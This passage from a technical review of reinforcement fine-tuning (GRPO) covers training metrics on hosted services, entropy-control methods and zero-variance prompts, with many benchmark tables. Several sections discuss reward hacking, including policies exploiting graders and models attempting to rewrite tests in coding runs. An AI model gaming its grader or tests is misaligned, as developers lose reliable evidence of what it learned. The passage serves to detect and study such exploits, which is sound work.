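| OpenAI | Not listed | Not listed | Validation answers only | Closing |

**Amazon Bedrock.** AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) lists loss, reward statistics, accuracy and the margin between good and bad rewards, but not entropy. This version is a draft for the European Sovereign Cloud, so other regions may differ. AWS's launch announcement also lists rewards, loss and accuracy. For open-weight models such as Qwen3 32B, customers also get `actor_entropy` and `actor_grad_norm`, according to AWS News' *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), a summary of an AWS walkthrough.

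*Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock* (AWS News, 2026) summarises best-practice advice that rewards should rise while entropy stays stable, but many ordinary GRPO runs would fail this test.

The customer's grader is a better source of evidence than these metrics. Bedrock uses GRPO and sends each answer to a reward function that the customer runs on AWS Lambda, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of the walkthrough *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*. The customer can have this function save every answer and score. If the saved data also identify each answer's prompt and training step, the customer can reconstruct the groups and run nearly all of the checks. Bedrock stops training automatically when it detects convergence, but this isn't evidence that the answers are correct.

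**Amazon SageMaker.** AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* guide lists average reward and the percentages of answers with high, medium and low rewards. This edition of the guide is for the China regions and still describes beta restrictions. When rewards are binary, the percentages give no information beyond the average. The service doesn't support validation data during training, so customers need to run separate evaluation jobs. As on Bedrock, the grader runs on Lambda and can save the answers it scores.

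**Fireworks** shows customers mean reward, loss and held-out reward, and a table of prompts, answers and scores for each step. Each entry's row ID identifies its prompt, so customers can group scores by prompt and find ties. They can also export the rollout data. Fireworks recommends reading 5–10 random rollouts every few epochs, which is a sensible way to catch obvious problems but a weak audit. If ten rollouts show no exploit, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is still 26%, and with five it is 45%.

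Fireworks automatically stops a job if all rollouts in an epoch receive the same score. This check won't catch a run in which every group is tied but some prompts always pass and others always fail. The Fireworks troubleshooting guide lists exploits as a possible cause when reward rises and then crashes, but in many of the published runs, reward stayed high after the exploit became dominant.

**OpenAI.** Customers get the mean training and validation rewards, separate means for each grader, and token counts. OpenAI also saves the validation answers and their grades. However, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives a timetable for closing almost all of this:

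- New customers lost access to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and active existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027.
- o4-mini, the only model that supported reinforcement fine-tuning, had a shutdown date of October 23, 2026, as did its fine-tuned versions.
- The Evals platform, where customers could inspect the saved answers, had a shutdown date of November 30, 2026.

If OpenAI kept to these dates, its customers could no longer run or inspect this kind of training by December 2026. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still expanding o4-mini reinforcement fine-tuning on its Foundry platform.

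Hosted training services can expose this information. Thinking Machines' service, Tinker, logs entropy and each rollout's reward and group number, according to its *RL Training Outputs* page. By default, it saves the full text for only four groups per iteration. It also drops groups with identical rewards before training and doesn't count them as part of any iteration. A customer should therefore check that the saved files include the groups in which every rollout scored high, which are the ones to audit.

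### What a customer can do with only mean reward and samples

Mean reward can show that ties are common. In the Bedrock walkthrough, reward on grade-school maths problems rose from 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97. If the rewards were binary and the groups had eight rollouts, a mean of 0.97 implies that, on average, every rollout got the high reward in at least 78% of groups ($0.97^8 = 0.78$). The mean doesn't show whether the answers in those groups were correct.

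If the trained model is still available, the customer can redo most of the checks on newly sampled answers. For example, the customer could sample eight answers to each of 200 training prompts (1,600 rollouts), run the original grader on them, pick out the all-high and all-low groups, and audit one accepted rollout from each of 60 all-high groups. The same model can answer held-out prompts for the second grader and the pass@k test. The sampling temperature should match the one used in training, because a lower temperature can produce more ties.

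Entropy is harder to recover from text alone. If the service returns the log-probability of each sampled token, the customer can estimate policy entropy by averaging these values and reversing the sign, provided that they sample at temperature 1 from the full distribution. Without log-probabilities, the customer can count the different final answers or methods for each prompt, but this gives only a rough measure of variety.

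Early checkpoints from the run may also be gone. OpenAI's system kept the three checkpoints with the highest validation reward. If an exploit also works on validation prompts, this rule favours checkpoints that use it and may discard earlier ones that use it less. A customer can avoid this by choosing in advance which steps to save, if the service allows it. With OpenAI's system, pausing a job saved a checkpoint at that step.

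## Do the clipping and entropy controls proposed since 2025 work?

Most of these controls keep policy entropy from falling to near zero. Outside the papers that introduced them, their gains in single-answer accuracy are small and inconsistent, but results for pass@k are better. Because the controls use only the grader's rewards and the policy's own probabilities, they preserve a rare exploit as readily as a rare correct method.

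### Raising the upper clipping bound

Clip-Higher, which *DAPO* introduced in March 2025, changes one number. GRPO normally uses the same clipping range in both directions. Clip-Higher sets the two bounds separately:

$$\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28$$

A token at probability 0.01 with a positive advantage can then reach 0.0128 in one batch, instead of 0.012, before its gradient becomes zero. This small difference compounds, so a token that reaches the limit every time climbs from 0.01 to 0.9 in about 18 batches instead of 25. The higher limit makes no difference to a token that starts at 0.9, because neither limit restrains it.

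The change therefore mostly helps unlikely tokens, and rewarding those tends to raise entropy. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* left the lower bound unchanged, because widening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens toward zero.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems and added its changes one at a time:

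| Training | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling, which replaces zero-advantage groups | 50% |

Clip-Higher clearly raised entropy, but it accounted for only 2 of the 20 points gained. With 30 problems, that is less than one extra problem solved per attempt at the test. Clip-Higher's share might have been different if the team had added the changes in another order.

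### Why the two bounds pull in opposite directions

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used random rewards to separate the effect of clipping from that of learning. Without clipping, these rewards leave entropy unchanged on average, to a first approximation, because they are unrelated to the text. Clipping changes entropy because it cancels only some of the updates.

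The upper clipping bound lowers entropy, and the lower bound raises it. The upper bound cancels further increases for tokens whose probability has already risen by 20%. Only a fairly unlikely token can rise that much, so most of the cancelled increases would have spread probability out. The lower bound cancels further decreases for tokens whose probability has already fallen by 20%. These tokens are also mostly unlikely, so lowering their probability further would have concentrated the distribution.

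For natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at one position is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}}-H)\;-\;p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}}-H)$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that a token sampled from the current policy lies below the lower bound, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average of $-\log\pi$ over such tokens. The other pair gives the same quantities for tokens above the upper bound. A token with probability 0.01 has a $-\log\pi$ of 4.6 nats. If the entropy $H$ at that position is 0.2, both brackets are positive, so the two bounds have opposite effects.

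The signs depend on one token having most of the probability, as is usual in trained language models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a single token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When Park's team started from random weights, which give nearly uniform probabilities, entropy stayed roughly constant despite clipping.

With both bounds at the usual 0.2, the upper one has the larger effect. Random rewards therefore lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, although the models learned nothing from them. The proofs assume that every context has its own logits, so the team also tested an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with AdamW. After one update, it copied the model and made the next update with neither bound, one bound or both. Adding only the lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, and adding only the upper bound lowered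 it by 0.0016.

Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems with true rewards, three times per setting. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Clipping | Single-answer accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower bound | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper bound | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

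Removing the upper clipping bound raised pass@32 by 5 points and left single-answer accuracy about the same. Entropy still fell, though less than with both bounds, so clipping adds to a decline that true rewards cause anyway.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that changes to the clipping range moved entropy in the same directions. With four updates per batch, widening the lower clipping range from 0.2 to 0.28 lowered final entropy from 0.018 to 0.016, while narrowing it to 0.12 raised final entropy to 0.047. Raising the upper clipping range to 0.28 increased final entropy to 0.539.

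### Does the effect on entropy matter for accuracy?

*Exploration vs Exploitation*, from December 2025, agrees that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards but disputes the effect on accuracy. It reports several training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards. With clipping, entropy fell, and accuracy on MATH-500 sometimes fell too. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved.

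The unclipped runs show that accuracy can improve while entropy rises. This is evidence against the suggestion by Park's team that random rewards affect reasoning mainly by lowering entropy. Low entropy also wasn't enough to improve accuracy. When the same model trained with clipping on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs with little gain.

The December study also argues that clipping is too rare to teach the model anything, since it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. It calculates that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping removes, assuming no token has a probability below one in a million. If the smallest probability is one in ten million, the formula gives no useful limit, so the training runs are better evidence than the calculation.

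Removing clipping altogether can destabilize training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained without clipping on random rewards improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained stably without clipping in *Revisiting Entropy*, but that run used true rewards and only four updates per batch.

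### Restraining the tokens with the highest covariance

Cui and colleagues proposed two controls based on their covariance formula. Both give every sampled token $y_i$ in a batch a score:

$$c_i=\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\bar{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. A high score means that the token's update should lower entropy. The controls then treat the high-scoring tokens differently, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) sets out:

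- **Clip-Cov** picks a small number of tokens at random from those whose scores lie within a chosen band, and sets their gradients to zero.
- **KL-Cov** ranks all the tokens by score and adds a KL penalty to a small top fraction, which holds the policy close to its earlier probabilities at those positions.

The arithmetic suggests that these methods often restrain unlikely tokens in failed answers, because those tokens tend to get the very highest scores. The methods are usually described as restraining likely tokens in successful answers. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is 0. A token with probability 0.99 and an advantage of 1 scores 0.29, while a token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of −1 scores 4.3.

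In Cui and colleagues' run, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged a score of 5.65. A likely token in a group of eight responses could hardly score that high, because its advantage is at most 2.65. Both methods therefore seem to work partly by protecting unlikely tokens from further penalties, much as a tighter lower clipping bound does.

verl's *Recipe* (2025) for these methods reports the following average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks:

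| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. The larger model gained mostly on hard problems. KL-Cov raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 21.8% to 36.8%, but on MATH-500 only from 84.2% to 84.6%. These are the best results for any control discussed here, and they come from the team that designed the methods. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes another covariance-based method, which reweights advantages with a smooth Gaussian function.

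### Steering entropy toward a target

Clip-Higher and the covariance methods push entropy upward without setting a target for it. An entropy bonus with a fixed weight has the same weakness, and its effect is hard to predict. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that the right weight depended heavily on the training data, so they adjust it during training.

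At step $k$, they add $\alpha_k$ times the policy entropy to the objective. If $e_k$ is the current entropy and 0.2 nats is the target, the rule is

$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & e_k\le 0.2\\ 0 & e_k>0.2\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+0.005 & e_k<0.2\\ c_k-0.005 & e_k>0.2\end{cases}$$

with $c_0=0$. If entropy stays below 0.2 for ten steps, the weight grows to 0.05. Once entropy recovers, the bonus switches off. (The weight presumably can't fall below zero. Otherwise, 100 steps above the target would leave it at −0.5, and the "bonus" would at first push entropy down.)

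Under this rule, the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2, while its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose steadily. But the same report describes a simpler remedy, which is to make only one update per batch. A 7-billion-parameter run that did this with no entropy bonus reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, close to the 70.2% of the released Skywork-OR1-7B. None of the one-update runs in that set of experiments collapsed. Runs with more updates per batch lost entropy faster, even with an adaptive entropy bonus or Clip-Higher.

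*Revisiting Entropy* controls entropy through the advantages instead. It multiplies the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight $\lambda$, which changes according to the current entropy:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\begin{cases}\max(\lambda_k-0.05,\ 0) & e_k<0.2\\ \min(\lambda_k+0.05,\ 1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight on rewards for above-average answers starts at 0, so the first update only penalises below-average answers. The weight takes at least 20 steps to reach its full value, and training reduces it again if entropy falls below the target. In practice, rewards lower entropy and penalties keep it up, so adjusting the weight can move entropy in either direction, whereas the Skywork bonus can only raise it.

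One drawback is that the weight also shrinks the rewards for unlikely tokens, which would have raised entropy. Hao and colleagues criticise similar reweighting methods for adjusting only some tokens, which leaves the others open to collapse. Their alternative, STEER, estimates how much each token's update would change entropy and reduces the weight of tokens whose estimated change is too large. It outperformed earlier controls in their maths and coding tests.

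### Comparing the controls on one model

*Revisiting Entropy* also provides the most useful comparison, because it applies the controls to the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the same 17,000 maths problems. In the table below, the maths columns show averages over five benchmarks. The last column shows single-answer accuracy on LiveCodeBench, which tests coding, a subject this training did not include.

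| Control | Final entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1% | 72.1% | 7.2% |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
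| Positive-token reweighting, target 0.20 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% | 6.9% |
| Dropping positive tokens at random | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% | 8.8% |
| Larger advantages at uncertain positions | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% | 11.8% |

All the controls except the last raised entropy, and the ones that did also raised pass@64 by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The table shows no clear benefit for single-answer accuracy, where the best control beat plain GRPO by 0.7 points and the worst trailed it by almost 2. Without a measure of variation between runs, such gaps are weak evidence of which control is best.

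The second-highest maths accuracy came from a method that did not preserve entropy at all. It gives larger advantages to tokens where the policy is uncertain, which is meant to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues explain that this can backfire because updates at uncertain tokens change entropy the most, so enlarging them speeds up any change in entropy already under way, including a collapse.

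Random dropping is a useful check on the covariance methods because it zeroes the gradients of a few positive-advantage tokens without considering covariance. It gave practically the same maths accuracy as Clip-Cov. However, Clip-Cov kept entropy more than three times as high and scored 2.7 points higher on pass@64, so choosing tokens by covariance may be worthwhile for a developer who cares about many-sample performance.

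The clearest drawback is in coding, where every control that raised entropy also lowered accuracy, in some cases by about half. Coding pass@64 changed by little more than 2 points, so the models could still find working programs but did so less reliably. The added randomness probably causes more errors, and a single wrong token can break a program.

### A 2026 comparison, with one failed run

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5: GRPO, three of the methods above, and EP-GRPO and GTPO, two other GRPO variants that take entropy into account. Each model trained for one pass over 8,000 problems. "Accuracy" below is the average over five maths benchmarks, with the model always choosing its most likely token. Pass@64 is for MATH-500.

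| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 92.8% | 19.5% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 24.4% | 93.0% | 31.7% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 24.4% | 91.2% | 33.4% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8% | 93.2% | Run failed | Run failed |
| KL-Cov | 23.4% | 93.6% | 35.7% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8% | 93.2% | 31.0% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 24.0% | 85.6% | 31.4% | 89.6% |

Methods that kept more entropy weren't always more accurate. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, Clip-Cov had the highest accuracy but one of the lowest final entropies, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. GTPO's entropy was close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet its accuracy was almost the same as GRPO's at both model sizes.

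GTPO's low entropy hurt its pass@64 scores, which were the lowest at both sizes. It also retained the least variety among correct solution methods. This fits the other studies, where entropy is more closely related to how many problems a model can solve in repeated attempts than to how often its first attempt is right.

The ranking could easily change, because each method was run only once and some of the benchmarks are very small. Most of Clip-Cov's lead over GRPO in the smaller model comes from six competition problems.

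Clip-Cov's failure in the larger model was far too big to be noise. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and never recovered. Its answers ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout then failed, so most groups had no reward variance and provided no learning signal. In most updates during this period, Clip-Cov's rule also selected no tokens, so the intervention had no effect in those updates.

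Yu and colleagues don't establish that Clip-Cov caused the runaway answers. The method worked in its designers' tests and in *Revisiting Entropy*. But the episode shows that an entropy control can fail to help a policy that has stopped earning rewards.

The study also helps settle the earlier disagreement about the covariance formula. Across pairs of checkpoints, the covariance between log-probabilities and measured logit changes predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases, and its size almost as well. Hao and colleagues had found almost no correlation, but they tested a version that estimates the logit changes from advantages. That estimate is probably the weak point, since the link between logits and entropy is basic calculus.

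### When entropy rises too far

In entropy explosion, the opposite of collapse, entropy keeps rising until the policy spreads probability over nonsensical tokens. *DAPO* describes a mild form. GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length, so gibberish and repetition in long answers were barely penalized, and both entropy and length rose unhealthily. Weighting all tokens equally fixed this.

The controls can push entropy above its starting level, as Clip-Higher did in *Revisiting Entropy*. An entropy bonus can also raise it rapidly if its fixed weight is too large. These are good reasons to use a controller that can either raise or lower entropy, such as positive-token reweighting. A related method in QwenLong-L1.5, a model for long texts, switches off updates from negative-advantage answers depending on the current entropy, and training lowers entropy while those updates are off.

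A fixed entropy target also ignores the effect of accuracy on average entropy. Yu and colleagues found that failed answers usually have higher entropy per token than successful ones, so the average falls as a model learns and fewer of its answers fail. Suppose successful answers average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4. The overall average is 0.34 at a pass rate of 30% and 0.24 at 80%, although neither kind of answer has become less varied. To hold the average at 0.34, a controller would have to add randomness that the model never had. This example is an inference from their measurements, but it suggests that a target should fall as accuracy rises, or apply only to successful answers.

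### Exploration when the reward is a majority vote

Majority-vote training is a hard test for these ideas because its reward favours collapse. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out how strong exploration has to be to counteract this, using "exploration" to mean any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers.

Their theory has three regimes. The policy always settles on one answer if exploration is too weak and always stays spread out if exploration is strong enough. In between, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. For example, suppose there are ten possible answers, the reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and the exploration term pulls the policy toward equal probabilities. The boundaries between regimes are then at exploration weights of 0.10 and 0.28. Raising the sampling temperature changes only the speed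 of the collapse, as it does with ordinary rewards.

The theory also covers a bonus for rare answers. An answer that appears $N$ times in a group of $G$ earns an extra $-c\log(N/G)$, where $c$ is the bonus weight. Near collapse, a typical mixed group has $G-1$ copies of the leading answer and one other answer. Their total rewards are:

$$\text{leading: } 1+c\log\frac{G}{G-1}\qquad\qquad \text{other: } c\log G$$

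The lone answer scores higher when $c\log(G-1)>1$. For groups of eight, this means a weight above 0.514.

That holds if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The division widens the gap between the two vote rewards from 1 to $G/\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.02 for a group of eight. The wider gap raises the threshold near collapse to 1.55 for a bonus added after the division, so a bonus large enough to work before the division can be too small after it.

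Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. After 200 steps:

| Bonus with weight 0.6 | Collapsed problems |
|---|---|
| None | 66–79% |
| Added before the division | 0–2% |
| Added after the division | 62–77% |

The well-placed bonus prevented collapse and kept more correct answers available: pass@32 was 71.0% with it and 56.1% without it. But pass@1 was only 36.5%, compared with 48.1% for ordinary majority voting and 35.4% before training. The bonus preserved variety but eliminated nearly all the improvement in single-answer accuracy.

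The researchers also used a separate reward model to pick the best of 32 answers to each problem. The chosen answers were correct 56.9% of the time for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the model trained without it, and 60.3% for the untrained model. By this measure, both kinds of training lowered accuracy.

Exploration doesn't correct mistakes here because, by a theorem in the study, an exploration term that treats all answers alike leaves the order of their probabilities unchanged. A wrong answer that starts as the most common one therefore stays the most common. The theorem treats each problem separately, whereas in a real model, training on one problem can change the order of answers to another. To reverse the order reliably, training needs information that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

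### Could entropy control help a policy find an exploit?

It could, although none of these studies measured exploit rates at different entropy levels. The argument is an inference from how the controls work.

GRPO can only reinforce an exploit that the policy has sampled. Suppose entropy collapse would reduce the probability of a rare exploit from 0.1% to 0.001%. Over 100,000 rollouts, the policy would then sample it about once, rather than about 100 times if entropy control had kept the probability at 0.1%. Once the exploit earns a reward, Clip-Higher also lets the probabilities of its unlikely tokens rise faster in each batch, and both effects help a rare correct method in the same way.

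Clip-Cov and KL-Cov might help an exploit even before it works. In Wu and Tang's coding runs, many early attempts to rewrite the tests failed, and both models went back to solving problems legitimately for a while. If failed attempts contain unlikely tokens, the covariance methods may protect some of those tokens from penalties, which could weaken the return to legitimate solutions.

He, Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when they exempted answers that hit the length limit from both the penalties and the group average. The share of such answers kept rising while overall training accuracy fell, which they regard as a form of reward hacking. Their change was unrelated to entropy, but it shows how a policy can drift toward failures that are not penalized.

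Entropy control can also prolong the competition between correct answers and exploits. On a single prompt, that competition slows in proportion to the failure rate and stops when every answer passes. If added randomness holds the pass rate at 95% instead of 99.9%, the balance shifts 50 times as fast toward whichever kind of answer is more common. A short, simple exploit may have a further advantage, because randomness is more likely to spoil a long correct solution than a stock phrase.

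Entropy control may also delay an exploit by keeping correct answers from disappearing, since Wu and Tang found that a good supply of correct answers has that effect. A bonus for rare answers also directly discourages an exploit that gives the same answer to a prompt every time, like the constant 0 in majority-vote training. Entropy control therefore seems riskiest while an exploit is still rare, and most helpful when correct answers are at risk of disappearing. Researchers could test this by training on a task with a known loophole at several entropy targets and counting the exploits with an independent grader.

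## What can be done with prompts whose answers all get the same reward?

Developers can discard these prompts, give them an artificial training signal, or change how the policy answers them so that the rewards differ again. Each approach has raised accuracy in some maths experiments with reliable graders. If the policy can fool the grader, discarding prompts can make an exploit harder to see in the training statistics, and an artificial signal can reinforce the exploit.

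### Discarding groups and sampling more prompts

*DAPO* replaces zero-advantage groups with new ones, a method its developers call dynamic sampling:

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample $G$ answers to each.
2. Grade the answers, and keep a group only if it contains both correct and wrong ones.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer. If the buffer isn't full, return to step 1 with more prompts.
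4. Once it is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

Every update then uses the same number of informative groups. Otherwise, the number shrinks as the model improves, and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier.

If a share $u$ of groups is unanimous, dynamic sampling needs about $1/(1-u)$ times as many rollouts to fill the buffer, which is twice as many at 50% and five times as many at 80%. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) found that 34% of groups were mixed in the first 200 steps for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and 44–49% for two larger ones. At those rates, dynamic sampling would need about three times as many rollouts for the small model and slightly more than twice as many for the larger ones.

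The benefit of dynamic sampling varies. It accounted for 8 of the 20 points that *DAPO* gained over GRPO on AIME 2024. On MATH, He and colleagues measured a smaller gain, from 65.0% to 68.3%, with 1.8 times as many rollouts. They reached 67.1% by dropping unanimous groups without replacing them, which only gives the remaining groups more weight in the average.

*DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually determine how long a batch takes. Its run reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. But generating answers can still take up most of the training time. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that generation took 156 hours of a 178-hour run of a 7-billion-parameter model with dynamic sampling.

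### Predicting which prompts to skip

Zheng and colleagues try to avoid generating the unanimous groups in the first place. Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt with probability

$$P(\text{skip}) = 1-p_e^{\,z}$$

where $z$ is the number of times in a row that the prompt's most recent groups were unanimous, and $p_e$ sets how readily GRESO tries such prompts again. If $p_e$ is 0.3 and the last three groups were unanimous, GRESO skips the prompt 97.3% of the time. A single mixed group resets $z$ to zero.

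GRESO keeps separate values of $p_e$ for all-correct and all-wrong prompts. It adjusts them by one percentage point per step, aiming for 8.3% of sampled groups to be all-correct and 16.7% to be all-wrong. It also samples fewer prompts when the buffer is nearly full. For example, if the buffer needs 20 more groups and half of recent groups had the same reward for every answer, it samples 50 prompts, which is the expected 40 plus a 25% margin.

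The prediction works because unanimous prompts tend to stay unanimous. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, over 90% of the unanimous prompts in a given pass through the data had also been unanimous in an earlier pass. But about 20% of previously unanimous prompts later produced mixed groups, so it is useful to retry them occasionally. *ReNCE* (2026) instead permanently removes prompts with a pass rate above 80%.

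The table compares average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Accuracy: dynamic sampling | Accuracy: GRESO | Rollouts: dynamic sampling | Rollouts: GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO and MATH | 48.4% | 48.5% | 7.6 million | 3.3 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO and MATH | 61.0% | 60.5% | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO and MATH | 57.8% | 57.5% | 13.1 million | 6.3 million |
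| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Open-R1 | 54.8% | 55.1% | 11.4 million | 3.4 million |

These rollout counts cover training only up to each run's best checkpoint, so they also depend on when that checkpoint came. Training time over a fixed 1,000 steps is a better comparison, and it fell from 178 hours to 88 for the 7-billion-parameter model on the DAPO and MATH data.

Predictions can go out of date. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this is most serious when prompt difficulty changes quickly.

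### Rewarding unanimous success and penalising unanimous failure

RL-ZVP, from *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), treats mixed groups exactly as GRPO does. In a unanimous group, it gives each token its own advantage:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha H_{i,t} & \text{all correct}\\ -\alpha\,(\max_k H_{i,k}-H_{i,t}) & \text{all wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here $H_{i,t}$ is the policy's entropy at token $t$ of answer $i$, the maximum is over that answer's tokens, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. Suppose an answer's highest-entropy token has 2 nats and another has 0.1. Their advantages are 0.2 and 0.01 in an all-correct group, and 0 and −0.19 in an all-wrong group. The aim is to reward the tokens where the policy makes real choices, and to avoid penalising them after a failure so that the policy can try other paths.

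Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on six maths benchmarks. Every method made the same number of updates:

| Method | 1.7B accuracy | 1.7B rollouts | 8B accuracy | 8B rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 172,032 | 49.9% | 540,672 |
| Dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 421,888 | 49.6% | 2,859,008 |
| GRESO | 32.4% | 272,030 | 49.0% | 2,159,104 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 172,032 | 55.1% | 540,672 |

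RL-ZVP did best without extra rollouts, but the 5-point gain on the larger model may partly be due to an unstable baseline. That model initially solved only about 2% of the problems in each batch, and its accuracy under GRPO dropped sharply during the first 200 updates.

The method is also sensitive to $\alpha$. On three of the benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 49.9% with $\alpha=0.1$ and 46.8% with GRPO. With $\alpha=0.05$ the gain disappeared, and with $\alpha=0.3$ the model did worse than with GRPO. Replacing the entropy formula with plain advantages of 1 and −1 also removed nearly all the gain. Le and colleagues take this as evidence for weighting tokens by entropy, but the replacement also made most advantages much larger, which alone could have caused the drop.

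Later comparisons suggest entropy isn't the best guide. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on zero-advantage groups and found that its method, which estimates how likely each token is to be correct, outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), RL-ZVP did better on language and video tasks, but worse on image tasks, than a method that trains on a teacher model's solutions to the hardest questions.

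### Adding virtual rewards

He and colleagues restore the missing variance with invented rewards. Their method, AVSPO, acts when the share of unanimous groups, the ACR, exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at 50% and adjusts slowly during training. AVSPO then adds $K$ virtual rewards to each unanimous group:

$$K=\max\big(1,\ \min(G,\ \lceil G\sqrt{\text{ACR}}\,\rceil)\big)$$

$$v_k=\begin{cases}1-\dfrac{k}{K+1} & \text{all correct}\\[2mm] 0.1\cdot\dfrac{K-k+1}{K} & \text{all wrong}\end{cases}$$

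The virtual rewards change only the mean and standard deviation in the advantage formula. They have no text attached, so they don't contribute gradients of their own.

With groups of eight and an ACR of 60%, $K$ is 7. In an all-correct group, the virtual rewards run from 7/8 down to 1/8, so the real and virtual rewards together have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Each real answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.77)/0.30, or about 0.77, while each real answer in an all-wrong group gets about −0.77. The 0.1 in the formula hardly matters, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards.

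Across six Qwen2.5 models, AVSPO's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO's. Part of this gain may be recovery of accuracy lost in training. On GSM8K, GRPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 89.2% to 71.8%, while AVSPO lowered it to 77.4%. Five of the six models ended below their starting accuracy on that benchmark even with AVSPO.

Most of AVSPO's benefit came from groups whose answers were all wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 58.6% to 63.2% when AVSPO acted only on all-wrong groups, to 60.8% with only all-correct groups, and to 67.2% with both.

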